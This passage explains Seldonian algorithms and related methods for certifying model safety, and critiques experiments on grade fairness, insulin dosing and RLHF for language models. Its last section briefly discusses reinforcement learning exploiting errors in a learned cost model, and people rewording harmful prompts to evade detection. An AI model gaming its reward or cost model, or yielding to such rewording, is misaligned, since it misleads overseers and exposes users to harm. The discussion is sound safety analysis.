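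For constraint j, the algorithm computes a lower bound for each of the l candidates and one upper bound, βⱼ, for the current treatment. Each bound uses the level δⱼ/(l + 1), so by Boole's inequality all l + 1 bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δⱼ. When they do, any candidate that passes has a true score at least as high as the current treatment's, because its lower bound is at least βⱼ. Every candidate that passes is then acceptable, so the algorithm can use the same data to choose among them.

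The algorithm is quasi-Seldonian because it uses the t bound. The argument also holds only if the user draws up the list before seeing the data, since choosing treatments that did well on the recorded days would bring back the multiple comparisons problem.

### All the data or part of it

The split design tests one candidate on part of the data at the full level δ, and the list design tests l candidates on all the data at a stricter level. For the hospital, which needs only one bound per candidate, Hoeffding's margins are equal when

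l = (1/δ)^(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the share of the data in D1. For δ = 0.05 and p = 20%, l is about 2, so the list design has the narrower margin only for one or two candidates. For p = 40% the break-even length is about 7, and for p = 50% it is 20.

Besides the margin, it matters whether the split design picks the right candidate from D1. Suppose the hospital has 1,250 ill patients and five ready-made models, and only one of them, with a true miss rate of 7%, has a good chance of passing. If the hospital tests each model on all the patients with the t bound at level 0.01, that one passes when it misses at most 102 patients, which happens about 95% of the time.

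In the split design with 250 ill patients in D1, the same model would pass the final test about 97% of the time. But candidate selection doubles the margin, so it predicts a pass only when the model misses at most 18 of those 250 patients, which happens about 60% of the time. Otherwise the algorithm may propose a worse model and return No Solution Found (NSF).

The list design therefore suits a short list of existing options. It cannot be used to search the weights of a neural network, where the number of possible solutions is infinite and δ/l would be 0. The split design works with any number of possible solutions because it tests only one of them. A designer can also combine the two by using D1 to reduce a large set to a small number k of candidates and testing each on D2 at level δ/k.

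### Learn then Test

Learn then Test, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates, Emmanuel Candès, Michael Jordan and Lihua Lei introduced in 2021, treats choosing a setting as a problem of testing many hypotheses. It starts with a trained model that has an adjustable setting, such as the score above which a screening model flags a patient. For each possible setting, the null hypothesis is that the risk exceeds the user's limit. The method tests these hypotheses on held-out data and limits the probability of any false rejection to δ. The user can then choose any setting whose hypothesis was rejected.

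The simplest form of this method is the δ/k rule stated as hypothesis tests. When the settings have a natural order, the method can also use fixed-sequence testing, which does not divide δ. The hospital would test thresholds in increasing order, each at the full level of 0.05, starting with the lowest, which flags nearly everybody. It would stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

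This works because the procedure can accept an unacceptable threshold only if the first truly unacceptable one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. With 20 thresholds and 1,000 ill patients, Hoeffding's test then allows 61 misses at each step instead of 45.

Retrying after NSF raises the chance of accepting an unsafe model because of the order in which users test models. A user usually starts with the most ambitious model, moves to safer ones after each failure and stops at the first success, so every unsafe model tried along the way could pass by chance. Starting with the safest model and stopping at the first failure avoids this, provided that the user fixes the order without looking at the test data. The drawback is that one unlucky failure ends the procedure, even if later models are acceptable.

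Prinster and colleagues compared Learn then Test with their own method on a language model's answers to medical questions. Each method had to choose a confidence threshold for removing doubtful claims while limiting the share of false claims among those that remained. Over 25 random splits of the data, their method kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test, and often many more. They attribute the difference to the stricter guarantee of Learn then Test, which limits the risk for a share 1 − δ of data sets, whereas theirs limits it only on average. The comparison therefore shows how many true claims are lost by requiring the stronger guarantee, not which method would keep more under the same guarantee.

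### Conformal Policy Control

The same researchers' main method, Conformal Policy Control, also moves from safe to ambitious. It needs a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is known to be at most the user's limit α, and an optimized policy π, which anyone may have trained in any way. It combines them into

π_β(a|x) ∝ min(π(a|x), β × π₀(a|x)),

where a is an action, x is the situation, and ∝ means that the values are rescaled to add up to 1. The number β limits how much more often the new policy may take an action than the safe one, before rescaling. A small β gives the safe policy and a large β gives the optimized one.

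For example, suppose the safe policy takes action A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, while the optimized policy takes A 30% and B 70% of the time. With β = 2, the two values are min(0.3, 1.8) = 0.3 and min(0.7, 0.2) = 0.2, so the combined policy takes A 60% and B 40% of the time. If A causes harm in 2% of uses and B in 20%, the harm rate is 3.8% for the safe policy, 14.6% for the optimized policy and 9.2% for the combination. A user who limits the harm rate to 10% could use the combination but not the optimized policy.

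The method chooses β using data from earlier policies, the first of which is the safe policy. It increases β step by step and uses importance weights to estimate the average loss of each combined policy, assuming that the next action will have the worst possible loss. It stops when the estimate exceeds α and keeps the previous β. This requires no retraining because the system can draw actions from one of the two policies and randomly reject some of them.

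The guaranteed limit on the average loss is looser than α. It is α + max(α, B − α) × s, where B here is the largest possible loss and s measures the relative change in the chosen β if one data point were replaced. With α = 0.10, B = 1 and s = 0.05, the limit is 14.5%. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which require too much computation, so the software approximates them.

In a synthetic test modeled on biological sequence design, the share of invalid sequences rose above 80% without control, while the method kept it near the chosen limit. The limits that improved the search were above 60%, much looser than most safety applications would allow.

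### Regulating a model that someone else trained

Prinster and colleagues contrast their method, which can make an unsafe policy usable by restraining it, with the Seldonian framework. They write that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but "cannot regulate an existing solution trained by some third-party algorithm."

The proof of the safety test doesn't depend on where the candidate came from, so a hospital can buy a model from a company and test it on data from its own patients. If the model passes, the hospital has the full guarantee, even if it knows nothing about how the model was trained.

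The claim is correct for a model that fails, because the safety test only accepts or rejects. Many models may fail. Curcio and colleagues ran the safety part of their test on 25 policies from a public collection, and only 6 passed. A user who tested the other 19 would learn that none could be certified but would not get a usable policy.

But a Seldonian algorithm also includes candidate selection, which may change a model before the safety test. The 2015 algorithm already did this by mixing a new policy with the initial one. In the example with actions A and B, an equal mixture of the two policies takes A 60% of the time and B 40%, exactly like the combination with β = 2. The new policy could come from another company, with the algorithm using D1 to choose the proportions and D2 to test the result. The algorithm could also use the formula for π_β and choose β in the same way. Similarly, a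 hospital could lower the flagging threshold of a purchased model that misses too many patients and then test the adjusted model. The claim is therefore true of the safety test but not of the framework as a whole.

Conformal Policy Control sets no data aside for a final test, but it requires a policy already known to meet the limit. If the hospital's doctors miss 15% of ill patients and its limit is 10%, current practice cannot serve as that policy. The hospital could start with a policy that flags every patient, or set a looser limit, as Prinster and colleagues suggest when users know little about what is safe. A Seldonian algorithm can test a new model against the 10% limit without a safe policy to start from, though the hospital still needs a fallback in case the algorithm returns No Solution Found.

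## Experiments with exam grades, insulin doses and language models

A proof bounds how often a Seldonian algorithm returns an unacceptable solution, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Experiments can show how much data the algorithm needs, how much accuracy it loses, and when the t bound is a bad approximation.

Experiments are less useful for confirming that an algorithm's failure rate is at most δ. If an algorithm breaks its constraint with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, 30 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 9.5%, and 200 runs rule out only those above 1.5%.

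### The hiring regression

On the artificial hiring problem, both of Thomas and colleagues' regression algorithms kept their failure rates below δ = 0.05. The t-test version usually returned a solution once it had data from about 10,000 applicants, while the Hoeffding version needed about 300,000 to do so.

The printed pseudocode describes the range b in Hoeffding's bound inconsistently, but judging by the larger number, the experiment probably used a value close to the correct one, 24. With 300,000 applicants and 80% of them in the safety data, the test has 120,000 pairs. If b is 24, the margin is then about 0.094, just under the tolerance, so lines should begin to pass at roughly this number of applicants. If b were 6, lines could have passed with about 17,000.

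The comparison also included least squares with a penalty on the difference between groups, weighted by 2, 4 or 8. With small training sets, even a weight that gave an average difference of about 0.1 often produced lines that broke the limit.

### Grades of 43,303 students

The first test on real data used records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The algorithms predicted each student's average grade in the first three semesters at university from nine entrance exam scores. Grades ran from 0 for an F to 4 for an A. The constraint had the same form as in the hiring problem, with men and women as the groups and ε and δ both set to 0.05.

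| Method | Average error for women minus average error for men |
|---|---|
| Least squares | −0.28 |
| Neural network with ten hidden units | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Least squares with penalty, λ = 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Least squares with penalty, λ = 1.0 | −0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian with penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian with penalty, λ = 1.0 | 0.01 |

The three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Thomas and colleagues call a difference of 0.27 significant because most grades lie close together near the top of the scale.

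The positive numbers in the last three rows are probably absolute values. The least squares model favors men, and the smallest change that satisfies the constraint is to shrink that advantage until it fits within the tolerance, which would leave a small negative number. According to the supplement, one of the quasi-Seldonian versions still overpredicted men's grades by more than 0.025.

The quasi-Seldonian models had a slightly higher mean squared error than the standard ones. Thomas and colleagues warn that readers often misread their chart of average errors, which shows bars near zero for both sexes, as proof of better predictions for every student. An average error near zero only means that overestimates and underestimates cancel within each group.

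This experiment provides little evidence about δ because the researchers used leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains a model on all students but one, predicts the grade of the student left out, and repeats this for every student. The quasi-Seldonian algorithms returned a solution in all 43,303 runs. But any two training sets share 43,301 of their 43,302 students, so the runs amount to a single trial repeated with tiny changes. An algorithm that broke its constraint on half of all data sets would still have about a 50% chance of satisfying it in every run here.

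The same problem affects a claim about the penalty method. With λ = 1.0 it kept the difference at −0.04, within the tolerance of 0.05. Thomas and colleagues argue from the error bars that the method would still exceed the tolerance with a probability greater than δ. But the models in leave-one-out runs are nearly identical, so the error bars mostly reflect how much errors vary from student to student, not how much the difference would vary between models trained on separate samples. The claim may well be true, since the method has no safety test, but this experiment can't establish it.

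### Five definitions of fairness

A second experiment on the same records tested δ more directly. The task was to predict whether a student's average grade would be 3.0 or higher, and the objective was the share of correct predictions. Thomas and colleagues ran the experiment once for each of five definitions of fairness, with δ = 0.05.

| Definition | What the constraint limits | Limit |
|---|---|---|
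| Disparate impact | Smaller ratio between the shares of men and women predicted to get high grades | At least 0.8 |
| Demographic parity | Difference between those shares | At most 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | Difference in false negative rates | At most 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | Difference in false positive rates | At most 0.2 |
| Equalized odds | Sum of the differences in the two error rates | At most 0.35 |

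The researchers ran 250 trials for each amount of data. In each trial, they drew a random training set and tested the resulting model on a larger set of the remaining students. The trials are not fully independent, because large training sets drawn from the same 43,303 students overlap. But small training sets share few students, and unfair models are most likely when the training set is small.

The Seldonian classifier, which uses Hoeffding's bound, and the quasi-Seldonian one, which uses the t bound, both had failure rates below 5% for all five definitions of fairness. With little data they often returned no solution, and their accuracy was sometimes low. With enough data they returned fair models close in accuracy to the best alternatives, many of which were unfair. Five standard classifiers that ignored fairness, such as logistic regression, typically broke the constraints at every data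 size.

Two of the comparison methods aim for fairness. Fairlearn, a software library, trains classifiers under a limit on unfairness. Fairness Constraints limits the covariance between a person's group and the model's predictions. Each method returned models that were unfair under at least one definition of fairness.

Part of the gap comes from the design of the comparison, which tested the methods against some limits they were not set to enforce. The version of Fairlearn the researchers used could enforce only demographic parity and equalized odds, so they had it enforce equalized odds in place of the other three definitions. Fairness Constraints targets disparate impact, but its covariance limit does not translate simply into a ratio of 0.8, so they tried three settings.

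Both methods often returned unfair models when trained on small datasets, even by the fairness definition each was built for. They apply their limits to the training data, with no held-out test and no margin for sampling error, so a model that just meets a limit in training can easily exceed it on new students.

The researchers did not run a safety test on Fairlearn's models, so the results do not show whether their own candidate selection is any better than Fairlearn's.

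Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E* later repeated the experiment with the group's newer software. It used 50 trials per data size instead of 250, a logistic regression model, gradient descent for candidate selection and a more recent version of Fairlearn. It raised the demographic parity limit from 0.15 to 0.2. It tested only one Seldonian algorithm, the quasi-Seldonian one, which was the only method to satisfy the constraints at every data size. The algorithm needed slightly less data than in 2019.

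The main change was in Fairlearn, which now reached nearly the best possible accuracy with almost any amount of data. It still violated the constraints, and at most data sizes it had a high probability of violating the disparate impact constraint. This makes the trade-off clearer, since a user with little data must choose between an accurate model that may be unfair and a Seldonian algorithm that may well return no model.

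The rerun tests the software more than the 2019 findings, because the same research group ran it on the same students' data. Its 50 trials are too few to confirm that the failure rate stays within δ = 0.05 at any single data size, since even 50 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 5.8%.

### Insulin doses for simulated patients

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, which does damage over the years, and too much can make it dangerously low within hours. Thomas and colleagues tested their reinforcement learning algorithm on the formula that a dose calculator uses:

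dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR.

CF and CR have to be adjusted for each patient. Suppose a patient's blood sugar is 158 mg/dL, the target is 108, CF is 12.5 and the meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrates. With CR = 10, the dose is 4 + 6 = 10 units. With CR = 8.5, it is about 11.1 units. For the patient in the main experiment, CR = 8.5 and CF = 10 led to frequent episodes of low blood sugar.

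The insulin experiments used a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in early testing. The simulated patient ate three meals a day, of random size and at random times. In the main experiment, a hypothetical physician chose a range of 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF, and the current treatment drew new settings from this range every day. The range included both nearly optimal and dangerous settings.

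The objective penalized every minute that blood sugar was away from the target, with twice the weight when it was below. The constraint covered only the penalty for low readings, which could be worse than under the current treatment with probability at most 0.05. The algorithm chose from 27 options, each drawing settings from a quarter of the physician's range.

For comparison, a second algorithm used the same importance sampling to estimate the reward of the same 27 options and returned the option with the highest estimate. The researchers ran each algorithm 200 times for amounts of data from 5 days to a year.

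The comparison algorithm always changed the treatment, and with little data it often made low blood sugar more common. Thomas and colleagues plot how often this happened on an axis that ends at 40%, but do not give the figures in the text. They estimate that the algorithm was safe at least 95% of the time once it had about 75 days of data.

The quasi-Seldonian algorithm did not make low blood sugar more common in any trial. It sometimes found a new treatment after one month of data, often after about 75 days, and always by about 180 days (described in the text as five months). The two algorithms therefore became useful at about the same time. With less data, the other algorithm made harmful changes, while the quasi-Seldonian algorithm usually left the treatment unchanged.

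With small amounts of data, the comparison algorithm sometimes returned treatments that were worse than the current one by its own objective, which already included a penalty on low blood sugar. A heavier penalty would not have fixed this, because the algorithm's estimates were too noisy and it had no way to account for the noise.

Thomas and colleagues argue that the Seldonian algorithm, rather than the physician's range, kept the patient safe, because the comparison algorithm had to stay within the same range and still caused harm.

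There were no failures in 200 trials partly because the test was so strict. With 27 options, each bound uses a level of 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. After 75 days an option has only about 19 relevant days of data, so its lower bound lies more than three standard errors below its estimate. The options also overlap, which makes the correction from Boole's inequality stricter than necessary.

The algorithm could pass such a strict test so early because it used an approximate model of the patient to predict each day's result. It then had to estimate only the difference between the prediction and the actual result, which varies less than the result itself. The model was the same simulator with different settings, chosen because its responses were similar to the patient's. A clinic would need a similarly good model of each real patient. Without the model, the results were somewhat weaker, and the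 algorithm did make low blood sugar more common in some trials, though in well under 5% of them.

The new treatments often increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar. This side effect may be undesirable, but the constraint covered only low blood sugar. The supplement gives the starting value for time with high blood sugar as 0.0583% of the day, but this is probably a fraction (5.83%), because 0.0583% of a day is less than a minute.

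### An experiment with no acceptable improvement

Thomas and colleagues then changed the constraint and ran 32 trials for each variant. The algorithm needed more data when the constraint counted only time below 70 mg/dL, probably because most minutes of the day contribute nothing to that score.

Another variant prohibited any increase in the time blood sugar spent above 180 mg/dL. The researchers checked all 27 options for this patient and found that each would either break the constraint or lower the expected reward. The Seldonian algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in every trial, while the comparison algorithm increased the time with high blood sugar even with a year of data.

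Thomas and colleagues call this ideal behavior, but the printed algorithm does not fully explain it. The algorithm removes an option only for failing the constraint and never checks whether the best remaining option has a higher reward than the current treatment. An option that shortened the time with high blood sugar by causing more low blood sugar would satisfy this constraint, and with enough data the algorithm would return it. The result probably occurred because the options differed too little in their effect on high blood sugar for a year of data to show that any of them was acceptable.

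A designer could prevent this outcome by adding a second constraint that the expected reward must not fall. When the researchers tested a constraint on the expected reward by itself, the algorithm changed the treatment only when the reward would rise.

The insulin experiments were also repeated on all ten simulated adults in the simulator, with each of the four constraints. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm's failure rate stayed well below 5% throughout, while the comparison algorithm frequently broke the constraints. Because 32 trials without a failure rule out only rates above 8.9%, the evidence for any one patient is weak, but consistent results across patients and constraints strengthen it.

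In another test, the physician started with poor ranges of 20 to 30 for CR and 5 to 10 for CF. The algorithm then found treatments that reduced both high and low blood sugar.

Thomas and colleagues present all of this as a demonstration. They say a clinical version would need a better dose formula that accounts for insulin still active from earlier injections, and more realistic simulations that include physical activity.

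### Constraints on what happens after a prediction

The grade experiments limited errors in predictions, but a prediction can also affect a person's life. For example, a young person predicted to find work might receive financial aid as a result. In *Beyond Prediction* (NeurIPS 2025), Weber, Metevier and colleagues apply the framework to such consequences, which they call repercussions. They measure each with a number R, where lower is better.

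Their constraint function is

g(θ) = E[R | group] − τ,

the average consequence of using model θ for the members of a group, minus a limit τ. The difficulty is that the records show only what happened after the predictions of an earlier model. The algorithm, called Theia, therefore uses importance sampling, with weights that compare how likely the new model and the old one were to make the recorded prediction. There is only one prediction per person, so the weights do not multiply over many steps. The rest is the usual split-data design. Weber and colleagues also prove that the algorithm is consistent, provided that results on samples converge to their true values and a few other mild conditions hold.

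The experiment tested the method on data about young people leaving foster care in the United States. The model uses five attributes, including race, to predict who will have a full-time job. Each of two racial groups had its own constraint, with δ = 0.1. The limit τ was the group's average recorded consequence under the old model, so the new model was not supposed to leave either group worse off. The experiment also required an accuracy of at least 75%.

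Across 500 trials, every model that Theia returned satisfied both constraints. Logistic regression, Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and the group's earlier quasi-Seldonian classifier did not reliably satisfy both. Theia began to return models with about 3.1% of the data and did so about 90% of the time with 12.5%. With little data, its accuracy was about 90%, lower than that of the other methods, but it caught up as the data grew.

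The people in this experiment are real but the consequences are not. The researchers generated each one with a formula:

R = −(α × prediction + (1 − α) × noise).

In the formula, the prediction is 1 for a job and 0 otherwise, the noise has a different distribution for each racial group, and α sets how strongly the prediction affects the result. Weber and colleagues used the formula so that they could vary α, and they did not give it to Theia.

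In this formula, the noise is the same whichever model makes the prediction, so the average of R for a group falls only if the model predicts a job more often. Apart from sampling error in τ, the constraint therefore requires the new model to predict a job for each group at least as often as the old one did. A model that predicted a job for everybody would satisfy it. The other methods aim instead for similar predictions or error rates across groups, so their failures mainly show that ordinary fairness definitions do not protect people from this kind of harm.

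The main comparison was also an easy case. With α = 0.9, changing a prediction changes R by 0.9, while the noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.1. With α = 0.1, changing a prediction changes R by 0.1, and the noise in one of the groups has a standard deviation of about 0.9. Weber and colleagues report that Theia needed more data and returned models less often as α fell. They also report that accuracy dropped from 95% to 90% in the hardest settings, but that no returned model broke a constraint.

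A second experiment used the financial records of 250,000 loan applicants, with age groups in place of racial groups. The researchers changed the relationship between decisions and consequences after the data collection to imitate a change in society. The returned models still satisfied the constraints. The proof does not cover such a change, so the result depends on the size and direction of the simulated change.

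The test also treats the limit τ as exact, although it is an average from the records. If the old model's recorded results happened to be worse than its true average, a new model could pass while being slightly worse than the old one. The insulin algorithm avoids this by also bounding the current treatment's score.

### Language models trained on human feedback

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from these comparisons to score responses, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses with higher scores. A method called Safe RLHF uses two scores, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm. It maximizes the average reward while trying to keep the average cost at or below 0, but it does not guarantee that the finished model meets this limit.

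In June 2025, Chittepu and colleagues added the Seldonian parts in a method called HC-RLHF, where g is the average cost minus a threshold τ. The method trains a candidate on one set of prompts, then uses 4,000 other prompts to compute a t bound on the average cost, with δ = 0.1.

The language model experiments applied the method to three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The human comparisons came from an existing dataset that labels helpfulness and harm separately.

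Candidate selection uses a much larger margin than the safety test. It requires the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation to be at most τ. The multiple is four times the t margin for one training batch plus twice the t margin for the safety data. With a batch of 32 responses, the number each processor handled, the margin is nearly one standard deviation, about fifty times the margin in the safety test.

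The large margin pushes the model well below the limit, and as expected, HC-RLHF produced fewer high-cost responses than Safe RLHF. It also did better on helpfulness. When both models' responses counted as safe, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's response higher 70% of the time for Llama 3.2-3B and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B.

These scores come from the same reward and cost models that guided the training. Chittepu and colleagues also used another language model to compare the responses. This judge is identified as GPT-4 in the main text but as GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, in the appendix. The table shows how HC-RLHF did against Safe RLHF.

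| Model and question | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B, overall on safety prompts | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, overall on safety prompts | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

HC-RLHF is ahead in every row, but by less than its own reward model's scores suggest. The helpfulness and harmlessness rows use 100 prompts each, so some of the lead could be due to chance. If the two Llama models were equally harmless, a split at least as uneven as 46 to 29 would happen about 6% of the time.

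Two other experiments tested the guarantee. In the first, Chittepu and colleagues trained the smallest model 30 times with τ = 0, on resampled sets of 1,000 training examples. Every candidate passed the safety test, and no returned model broke the limit. Thirty runs without a failure barely rule out a failure rate of 10%, the δ they chose. More importantly, no candidate was unsafe, so the runs don't show whether the safety test would have rejected an unsafe one.

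The second experiment tested stricter limits on the Llama model, with one training run for each. HC-RLHF produced a safe model at all five values of τ from 0 to −12. Safe RLHF produced one at 0, −4 and −7 but not at −9 or −12. The researchers acknowledge that a single run cannot establish a failure rate. HC-RLHF's result is probably due more to the larger training margin than to the safety test, which as printed omits τ and so would not enforce the stricter limits.

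Running more trials would take a lot of computation, because each one requires training a language model. The hiring experiment could run 200 trials for each amount of data because each trial only fitted a straight line.

### What the test certifies when a model scores the harm

In the hospital example, g counts events that anyone can check, such as an ill patient whom the screening model missed. In HC-RLHF, g is the average output of another neural network, the cost model. The safety test limits the probability that this average is above τ. Whether people would call the responses harmless also depends on how well the cost model matches their judgment.

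One problem is the meaning of zero. The cost model learns from comparisons, and its training assumes that

Pr(people judge response a more harmful than b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C(a) − C(b)))).

Here C is the cost of a response. If one response's cost is 1 higher than another's, people should judge it more harmful 73% of the time. Because the formula contains only the difference between costs, adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well. But a language model with an average cost of −2 would then have an average of 3 and fail a test with τ = 0.

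Safe RLHF deals with this by adding training terms that raise the cost of harmful responses and lower the cost of harmless ones, so the sign of a response's cost reflects whether it was judged harmful. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out. Their threshold of 0 therefore has no fixed meaning, although their charts treat it as the line between harmful and harmless. This undermines a main argument for the framework, that users can choose a tolerance because they understand its unit, as a doctor understands a miss rate of 10%. Nobody can say in advance what an average cost of −4 means.

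The average also lets good responses compensate for bad ones. If 98 of 100 responses have a cost of −5 and the other two have a cost of 10, the average is −4.7, which satisfies a limit of −4. A user who worries about rare but serious harm could instead define g as the share of responses whose cost is above some level, minus a tolerance. Each response would then count as 0 or 1, so the exact binomial bound would apply.

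Errors in the cost model are harder to deal with. Reinforcement learning searches for responses with high rewards and low costs, so it can find responses whose costs the cost model underestimates. Chittepu and colleagues describe this effect for the reward, where the score can keep rising while the quality of the responses falls. The same could happen with the cost. New prompts in the safety test do not help, because the same cost model scores the responses. The hospital has a similar problem when its records omit undiagnosed patients, but its screening model is not trained to exploit that gap.

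The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the data. Chittepu and colleagues note that harmful requests may become more common and that people may reword them to avoid detection. People who want a harmful answer will keep trying prompts until one works, which makes the assumption less plausible for language models than for patients.

Human judgment of the responses in the safety data would be a more direct measure. Suppose the user wants at most 1% of responses to be harmful, with δ = 0.1. Under the exact binomial bound, a candidate would pass if people examined 230 randomly chosen responses and found none harmful, or 388 and found at most one. The user would have to choose the sample size in advance. Either sample is a small share of the 4,000 prompts in the safety test, and the cost model could still guide the training.
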